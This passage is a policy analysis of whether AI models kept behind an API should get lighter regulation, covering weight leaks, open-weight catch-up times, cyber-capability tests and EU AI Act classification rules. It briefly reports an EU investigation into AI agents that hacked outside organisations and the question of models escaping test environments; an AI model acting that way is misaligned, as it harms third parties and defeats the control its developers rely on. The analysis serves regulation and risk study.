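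In both leaks, outsiders already had copies, so nobody needed to break into the developer's servers. These cases are strong evidence against giving a lighter designation to models whose weights customers or partners hold, but much weaker evidence about models that never leave the provider's servers. Still, a spy agency that stole such a model would probably keep the theft secret, so the short list of known leaks is only mildly reassuring.

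Mensch described Miqu as an old model, built on Meta's Llama 2, and the leaked copy was compressed. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the copy still matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. A leak isn't necessarily harmless just because the developer considers the model out of date.

Elon Musk's company xAI has published older models after moving on to newer ones. It announced Grok-1 in November 2023 (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*) and put the weights online the following March. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the company released only the raw model from the end of the first phase of training, before any tuning for conversation. Tests of the Grok chatbot would therefore have been a poor guide to how this version behaved. A regulator would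 need to test the files the company intends to publish, which may differ from the product customers have been using.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its weights much faster. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model's launch in the company's apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), written before the weights were released, noted that "open-weight" was still only an intention. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) then confirmed that they had appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. K3.1 Pro would have met a simple legal definition of an API-only model for the 12 days before its weights appeared.

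A short closed period does little to reduce misuse over a model's life. If misuse would otherwise happen at a steady rate, the average reduction over a period is:

**reduction while closed × days closed / days in the period**

In the invented example used earlier, closed release cut total harm by 46%. Staying closed for 12 days would cut harm over a model's first year by an average of only 1.5% (0.46 × 12 / 365). Staying closed for nine months, roughly the delay for the largest GPT-2, would cut it by about 33%. A designation that assumed the full 46% for the year would overstate the reduction in both cases, but by far more for the 12-day model.

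Many closed models stay closed. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude Mythos Preview since announcing it in April 2026. Alibaba has published the weights of many earlier Qwen models, but it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. Qwen4-Max is a weaker counterexample because it has been out for only about three weeks.

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. When the company published Grok 2.5 that August, Musk said Grok 3 would follow within six months, according to Jiang in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Musk repeated the commitment in February 2026. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, described the model as still closed about a year after the original promise. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a regulator can't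 treat an announcement as proof of future publication.

The table includes only closed models whose weights became public, so its seven cases can't show how often this happens. Planned releases are also much easier to find than thefts, so the ratio of five to two is weak evidence of which route is more common. The cases do show that a model can go from closed to public in less than two weeks, and that the developer sometimes knows from the start that the weights will be released.

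### What changes on publication

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still monitor its own API, ban customers there and update the version it hosts, but none of this affects copies that others have downloaded. Someone whom Moonshot had banned from its API in October could have downloaded K3.1 Pro in November. If researchers find a way past a published model's safeguards, the developer can release a repaired version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June worked because customers could not go back to the old version.

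Altered versions also multiply because, as NTIA notes, changing a model usually takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. The developer may never learn that these versions exist.

Size can slow this down. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed to half a byte each. Even the compressed version is too large for an ordinary home computer, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. NTIA points out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. If the main cloud companies and download sites stopped offering a dangerous model, casual misusers might lose access to it, but a criminal group or government with its own servers would keep its copy.

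The effect of publishing a model's weights also depends on which models people can already download. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3's ability to exploit software flaws and found that K3 beat GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber work as of June. Publishing K3 therefore let anyone download more capable hacking help than before, though the best closed models remained well ahead. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". NTIA agrees that comparison with existing open models matters, but adds that the existence of other unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

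### Safeguards that remain in the copies

Some protective measures survive publication because they change the model itself. Moonshot tried one with K3.1 Pro. Maier explains that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

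Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

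The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). They would make little difference to an attacker with several possible targets. If success on one task didn't affect the chance of success on another, an attacker who needed to solve just one of two tasks would succeed 99% of the time with the uncut version and 96% with the released one.

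The result looks better beside other open models, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. On this test, the cuts kept K3.1 Pro below what people could already download, and without them it would have set a new high. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the overall frontier of cyber capability with its open weights. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, though Maier notes that outsiders can't check that comparison.

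Removing training material should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, which fine-tuning can easily reverse. To add the missing ability, someone would have to collect suitable data and retrain a very large model. But a lot of security research is public, so a well-funded group could probably do it, and a model with web access might look up some of what it lacks. Removing the material could also make the model less useful to defenders, such as the teams Moonshot mentions that check old code nobody else has reviewed.

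A regulator could sensibly give some credit for such cuts, whether the model is open or closed, because they last after the weights become public. The credit should depend on how capable the released model still is. A company that cut its model's score from 90.5% to 81% would have made a real effort, but the model could still do most of what worried the regulator.

### Rules for later publication

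A law could require notice before a company publishes the weights of a model with a lighter designation. A company like Moonshot, which announced its plans at launch, would find this easy. But notice helps only if the regulator has the time and power to act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch. They found that its safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'*), but Moonshot still published the weights.

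Moonshot is based in Beijing, so British and American regulators could not simply have ordered it to wait. They have more influence over companies in their own countries that want to use or host the model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register of advanced models and would require businesses to check that a model is registered before using it. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from offering newly published weights until the regulator had reviewed them, although people could still download the files elsewhere.

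The register would record whether users can get a model's weights, training data and code. Developers would register a model before deployment and then confirm or update its entry twice a year. That is too slow to track the release of weights, because if a company published them at a random point in the six-month cycle, the entry would be wrong for three months on average. Developers should have to give separate notice before publishing weights. The EU requires a new notice when facts change, but a notice that arrives after the weights are online is too late to prevent their release.

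A company can report a leak only after it has happened, but regulators could still require the report within hours so that the government can warn likely targets and ask hosting sites to remove the files.

The law could also require a new risk assessment that treats the model as if it had been open from the start. Testers would assume that nobody monitors the model, that users have removed its refusals and that skilled people have retrained it. McKernon and colleagues argue that regulators will need to verify the safety of open models before release, and to a higher standard than for closed ones. Requiring a new assessment is probably the most useful rule for a planned release, provided the regulator can delay or block publication if the results are bad.

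After a leak, a full assessment would come too late to prevent the harm. Before granting the lighter designation, the regulator could instead ask for a shorter assessment that tests the model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards turned off. If the weights then leaked, officials would already know how serious the problem was. The test would bring back some of the work the lighter designation was meant to remove, and supporters of that designation might object. Without the test, though, the regulator would have little idea how much safety depended on the model staying closed.

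A minimum closed period is simpler to enforce. A company that accepted the lighter designation might have to wait, say, six months before publishing the weights. NTIA quotes Solaiman's observation that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years", so 12 days is unlikely to be enough. But a fixed period would be too short for some models and too long for others, delaying people who want to adapt a harmless one. It also wouldn't have prevented either known leak. A longer wait gives outsiders with early copies more time to leak them, so the rule should keep the weights on servers run by the provider or its hosting partners until the period ends.

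If a model lost the lighter category automatically, the company could not keep credit for protections it had given up. The category should lapse when the company announces or gives notice that it will publish the weights. If the heavier duties began only on the day of publication, the company would have to test the model when the results could no longer change the decision to publish. Under this rule, K3.1 Pro would never have qualified, because Moonshot announced the API and the weights on the same day. Grok 3 would have lost the lighter category in August 2025, and xAI could have applied again if it later dropped its plan to publish.

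A leaked model should lose the lighter designation too, though this may seem harsh on a company that has just suffered a theft, because the danger is the same whether or not the company was at fault. Fines can still depend on whether the company was careless, and keeping them separate from the change of designation would make companies less afraid to report a leak. The company's new duties should be ones it can still carry out, such as testing the unprotected model and helping hosts recognise copies.

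Security duties should apply in every category. They don't affect a company that decides to publish its weights, but they are the only one of these rules that makes a leak less likely. A closed model would get a lighter designation because its weights are kept private, so it makes no sense to relax the duties that keep them private. The duties should also cover anyone to whom the provider gives a copy, since LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people who had been given copies. Mistral had put a hidden identifying mark, or watermark, in the Miqu copy. This can help a company trace a leak to a particular customer, and may make the customer more careful, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the file.

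It seems best to impose security duties throughout, test the model without safeguards before the lighter designation begins, end that designation on notice of publication, and then carry out a full assessment. A fixed waiting period adds less once these measures are in place, because the time needed would depend on what the assessment found.

### The case for staged opening

Opening a model in stages is still more cautious than publishing the weights on the first day. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can see how people try to misuse it and can retrain it before anyone else has a copy. Outside testers can examine it, and software companies can use it to fix their products before the weights are public, as in Project Glasswing. Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually, and a closed period is one way to achieve this.

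However, seeing little misuse while a model is closed is weak evidence that releasing its weights will be safe. API customers face refusals and filters, and most of them can't retrain the model. People who want to misuse it may also be waiting until they can download it. The developer would learn more by letting a few trusted testers do on its servers what anyone will be able to do once the weights are public, including fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals.

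If the law treated staged and immediate releases the same, companies would have less reason to use a closed stage. To encourage the closed stage without giving the model a lighter designation, a regulator could let a company use its monitoring records and outside test results in the assessment for publishing the weights. This might shorten the review. To get that benefit, the developer should state in advance which findings would make it delay or cancel the release.

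## How long open-weight models take to catch up

Even if a company never releases its weights, another developer may release an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone the company has banned can download. Closed release can therefore keep a capability from misusers for at most the open-weight lag, the time between the capability's first appearance in a closed model and its match in an open-weight one.

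### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers give closed and open models the same tests, combine the results into one score, and find when a closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

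A regulator deciding about Fable 5.1 would need the 64-day figure, which is how long its level of capability was available only in closed models. The 93-day figure is how far behind the best open-weight model is now, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one. Neither figure predicts how long the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, will stay ahead. It scored 368, and no open-weight model had matched that score by 3 December.

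Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted the two as matched if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months. The looser rule probably suits a regulator worried about misuse, since a model that is almost as good may be good enough for a criminal.

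The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, borrows a method from school exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

**odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)**

In May 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method two months later.

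Another way to measure the lag is to compare the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, counted in human working time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to such data from the research group METR and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any given time they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74).

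| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight model on each day since January | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a similar set of tests | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | The length of task that models can finish | About 4.4 months |
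| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on Artificial Analysis's main index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

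Developers can also train models to do well on tests they know about. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI chose its tests, some of them unpublished, before seeing any results. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because it tests a harder skill, but Epoch also reports that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason.

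On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so tests this easy could hardly show a lag of any length. Tests hard enough for today's models are unsuitable for comparisons over several years, because they put the models of 2023 near the bottom in no reliable order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, instead used tests from the same period as the models it compared, and found that DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

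All these methods count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open models could therefore take longer to match the first model to reach a given score, although the public couldn't misuse that model while only its developer was using it.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, which can change a lot from one release to the next. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, nine points below Claude Fable 5. Mozilla reported that by September the best open model was three points behind the leader.

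*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the price of one long simulated attack across models. At advertised prices, an attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. A comparison that gives each model the same number of attempts may overstate how much an attacker loses by using the weaker model.

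The lag is longer for people who want to run a model at home, where no commercial host can see what they do with it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

### No steady trend

Epoch estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. That lag matters to a company that won't use Chinese models, but a criminal can use the best open-weight model from any country.

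In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated from a shrinking gap to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The two used different indexes from Artificial Analysis, but the failed forecast is a good reason not to write a law that assumes the gap is about to close.

### Cyber and biology

A regulator that credits restricted access with lowering misuse needs to know how long open-weight models take to catch up on dangerous skills, because that lag may differ from the average. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the general index, but its hacking results were much weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious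 outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading models reached 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

GLM-5.3, the next strong Chinese model, scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training, and its cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

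AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure came from long simulated attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

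In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3's hacking ability with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the scores behind that estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. Epoch measured the lag up to October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 became available, so the lag at its release was nearer five months.

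None of these sources gives an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

If help with pathogens depends mostly on scientific knowledge, open-weight models may lag less there than in hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on a set of olympiad problems, against 83% for Mythos Preview, while on the Chrome flaws it scored 21.4% against 57.2%. General science tests are weak evidence, though, because answering exam questions is very different from helping someone make a pathogen. A regulator would need a direct test before setting a credit for biology.

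### The value of a temporary lead

Once an open match exists, a misuser no longer needs the closed model. The benefit of closed release over a longer period is then:

**share of open-release harm avoided = r × min(L, T) / T**

Here *r* is the cut in exposure while the closed model has no open match, *L* is the lag and *T* is the period the regulator cares about. The formula takes the smaller of *L* and *T* because any lag beyond the period doesn't count. The earlier calculation for developers that publish their own weights works the same way, except that here the benefit ends when a rival's open model matches the closed one. The table sets *T* at 24 months. The 90% cut is an assumption, and the 46% cut comes from the invented example of skilled and unskilled misusers.

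| Lag | Harm avoided if *r* = 0.9 | Harm avoided if *r* = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 6% |
| 6 months | 22.5% | 11.5% |
| 12 months | 45% | 23% |

If open-weight models take six months to catch up, even very good access controls avoid less than a quarter of the harm over two years. They would avoid about 8% with the 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Fable 5.1's level.

The formula assumes that misuse would otherwise happen at a constant rate. If it instead rises steadily from zero as criminals learn to use the model, the first six months contain only a sixteenth of the two-year total, and the harm avoided falls from 22.5% to about 6%. If misuse halves every six months because defenders fix the weaknesses it relies on, the first six months contain more than half of the total, and the harm avoided rises to 48%. Rising misuse seems more likely for scams, which people can repeat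 indefinitely, and falling misuse for attacks on particular software flaws.

The formula also assumes that everyone whom closed release had stopped switches to the open model as soon as it appears. If only a share *s* of the blocked misuse moves across, the harm avoided becomes:

**r × [L + (1 − s) × (T − L)] / T**

With a six-month lag and *s* at one half, closed release avoids 56% of the harm instead of 22.5%. So *s* matters as much as the lag, but nobody seems to have measured *s*. Skilled groups would probably switch quickly, while unskilled people might not, though commercial hosts and shared copies with refusals removed make switching easier. Some misusers may also settle for a weaker open model before one catches up, in which case the value used for *r* is too high.

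A short lag weakens the case for keeping a model closed because it limits the extra harm from publishing it. If an equally capable model will be downloadable in three months, publishing this one adds three months of exposure. A supporter of open release could fairly use this to argue against heavier duties for open models. It doesn't help a company that wants lighter duties for a closed model, because keeping that model closed provides only three months of protection.

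By Anterola and colleagues' central estimates for cyberattacks, three months of trusted access instead of open weights would avoid about $34 billion of harm. The estimates are rough, but they show why a benefit that looks small as a percentage might still matter.

The formula also covers only one model, whereas a policy applies to many. If every leading company keeps each new model closed, the best model the public can download will always be several months behind. If the harm that the best downloadable model can do doubles every year, a six-month lag would cut the harm at any given date by about 29% (1 − 2^(−6/12)), ignoring misuse of the closed models themselves. That reduction would last as long as the lag did, which makes the case for closed release stronger than the single-model calculation suggests. But the benefit depends on nearly all the leading developers staying closed, so a lighter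 designation would reward a company for a benefit that a competitor could end by releasing its own model's weights.

### A head start for defenders

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which was also Anthropic's reason for Project Glasswing. Preparation can reduce harm even after an open match appears. If it cuts the later harm by a share *d*, the total avoided is:

**[r × L + d × (T − L)] / T**

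With *r* at 0.9, a six-month lag and a two-year period, a lasting cut (*d*) of 20% raises the harm avoided from 22.5% to 37.5%. Only the improvement defenders gain from having the model before attackers should count in *d*, since defenders could also download an open model. This benefit therefore depends on vetted access, because a public API with weak checks gives attackers and defenders access on the same day.

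Finding flaws early helps only if the repairs reach users in time. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. A victim would only have to open a web page for an attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Until a published fix reaches users, an attacker with an open-weight model can use it to build an attack.

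Firefox updates itself for most people, but VulnCheck found few recorded fixes on Glasswing's public list. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical flaws in October that strained emergency responders, but sees the effort to patch them as a sign that the system is working. Whether five or six months is long enough probably depends on the slowest organisations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who points out that hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

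Defenders use open models too. According to the same article, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself, and its chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A hospital that can't get into a trusted-access program might reasonably prefer using an open model to waiting for a large software company to finish fixing its software.

If a regulator gave credit for a company's head start over open-weight models, it should ask for evidence that the company used that time. The number of software flaws found is easy to report. The share of affected machines patched before a comparable open-weight model appeared would be much harder to collect but far more informative.

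### Copying closed models

A rival can shorten the lag by copying a closed model's answers, as the users of the fraudulent Anthropic accounts did. If copying cut a lag from six months to four, the harm avoided over two years would drop from 22.5% to 15%. A provider that fails to detect copying therefore delivers less of the benefit it wants credit for.

Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much copying contributes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying may explain why K3 did worse at hacking than its general ability would predict. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards would also help keep the lag long for the skills they block. GLM-5.3 is a reason for caution, since its hacking ability rose sharply within weeks of K3's release. Interconnects'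 *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on how Chinese companies keep up, says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

Limits on copying therefore belong among the conditions for any credit, but they wouldn't guarantee a long lag.

### When credit should expire

A credit for closed release should end when an open-weight model matches the closed one on the dangerous capability that justified the credit. A general capability index is the wrong trigger because it doesn't track that specific capability. Such an index would have put K3 about three months behind the frontier even though K3 still failed at the most serious kind of attack. It could also miss a model that is average overall but unusually good at biology.

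A public testing body would have to declare when an open-weight model has caught up, because both companies involved have a stake in the result. This looks feasible for cyber capabilities, since CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model on 16 June. For biology, someone would first have to build a test that measures how much useful help a model gives.

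The credit is for keeping a capability out of reach, so the reason for it ends once an open-weight model matches that capability. Companies will object that they would face heavier duties because of something a competitor did. A better objection is that their model adds little danger once the open model is available, so the heavier duties would arrive when they were less useful. A regulator could answer this by ending the credit and then reviewing whether the heavier category still fits, given what people can already download. That review should apply to open and closed models alike. It might keep some duties for a closed product that novices find much easier to use than the matching open model.

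Closed release does the most good while a model is more capable than any open-weight model. During those months, regulators also know the least about what the model can do and most need test results and incident reports. A lighter designation based on closed release would reduce developers' duties during this period and restore them only after open-weight models had caught up, when those duties would matter less.

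Giving the credit a fixed term, renewable only if the company shows that no open-weight model matches its own, would be simpler than monitoring every new release. But estimates of the catch-up time range from two to eight months, so no single term would fit well. The regulator would also have to work fast. If it had taken three months to approve a credit for Fable 5.1, K3.1 Pro would have matched that model on the general index before the approval.

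## How current law classifies closed models

The EU, California and New York all decide which models carry the heaviest duties without considering whether the public can download the weights. The EU, which has the most detailed procedure, gives a company almost no credit for closed release when it classifies a model, but gives some credit afterwards.

### The EU procedure

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers API-only models as well as downloadable ones. The more heavily regulated category, models with systemic risk, is mainly for those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities.

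A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually know well in advance, because they have to reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. A company over the threshold reports its estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains its method. A company that expects to stay under has to keep counting throughout the model's life, because later training adds to the total. A model launched at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would enter the category after another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, even if nobody new could use it.

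Suppose a company commits in January to a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will finish in June, and plans to launch the model in September. Its notice is due in January, when the company may not have decided whether to open a public API, admit only vetted customers or publish the weights.

Along with its notice, the company can argue that its model is an exception. It would usually try to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, using actual or forecast test results and details of the model's size, data and training. The company has the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The standard changes over time because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that scores far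 below the current leaders would have a reasonable case, whether or not its weights were public.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's code of practice asked for a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption, and for the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability. Neither change would help a company with a closed frontier model.

The heavier duties apply while the European Commission considers the company's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the company, but the company must notify the Commission again if it learns of a substantial change in the facts. The Commission says in its FAQ that it may also consider information that arrives after the notice and set conditions for reassessing the case.

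The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

### Paragraph 40

In paragraph 40 of its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers mitigations "not suitable grounds" for keeping a model out of the systemic-risk category, whether the company has already put them in place or only plans to. This rules out the argument that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk because only vetted customers can use it. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risks, and the company still has to assess and reduce them. The company can count the same mitigations towards that duty.

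According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a company can contest the classification if its model would pose no systemic risk even without any safety or security measures. Suppose a model could help a skilled team shut down a power grid, and its developer offers it only to 50 vetted electricity companies. The model would be dangerous without the vetting, so it stays in the systemic-risk category. Few leading general-purpose models could pass this test, since most of the capabilities that help vetted experts would also help criminals.

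Paragraph 40 doesn't mention APIs or vetting. A company could argue that private weights are one of the model's "specific characteristics", which the Act allows the company to rely on, rather than a mitigation. This argument seems weak because the code of practice lists limits on access among its examples of safety mitigations, and a company can change who has access without changing the model.

The Act's preamble offers a better argument. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds may reflect how a company brings its model to market and how many people the model might affect. The Commission can adjust the thresholds, so it could propose a higher one for closed models. But the passage doesn't require this or favour closed release. A regulator could also use it to lower the threshold for open-weight models, out of concern that publication is irreversible,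 or for popular APIs, out of concern about mass use. For now, the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to all models.

Paragraph 40 is also just the Commission's reading of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively. A provider could ask the court to take a different view, but it would be citing its safeguards to avoid duties meant to check those safeguards.

The rule appears not to have changed in 2026. The official text is still the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different dates for guidelines on the same subject, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but the content it describes matches the 2025 version. The law firm's summary of the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists no change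 to how the EU classifies models with systemic risk.

A change to the threshold is more likely. In an internal note, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A higher threshold would free some closed models from the heavier duties, but it would also free open-weight models with the same training compute.

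The Commission counts first supply through an API as placing a model on the market, so a company can't avoid the rules by arguing that it never released its model. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. An insurer that built a general-purpose model and used it only to decide customers' claims would probably have placed it on the market.

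The law is less clear on models still in testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Checks on customers can't prevent harm by a model that no customer has used, and a lighter category for closed models might remove duties that address this danger.

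### When a popular API raises the category

Closed release can count against a model. When the Commission itself considers designating a model, it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute). Five cover the model's size, data, training compute, types of input and output, and test results. The other two cover its market reach and its number of registered end users.

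The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only one of the seven criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, so it doesn't put the model in that category by itself. The Act sets no equivalent number for end users.

These criteria matter most for models below 10^25 FLOP, since the presumption already covers those above it. For example, if 12,000 European businesses used a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP through an API, the Commission could cite that reach, along with strong test results, as a reason to designate it. If the developer had published the weights without requiring registration, thousands of businesses might be using the model without being counted. The reach criterion is therefore much easier to apply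 to a closed model than to an open one, even when the open one is more widely used.

Customers who reach the model through a cloud platform should presumably count too, because the wording refers to users the model has been made available to, not users who have a contract with its developer. A provider with 4,000 direct business customers in the EU and another 8,000 through a cloud company would then exceed the threshold.

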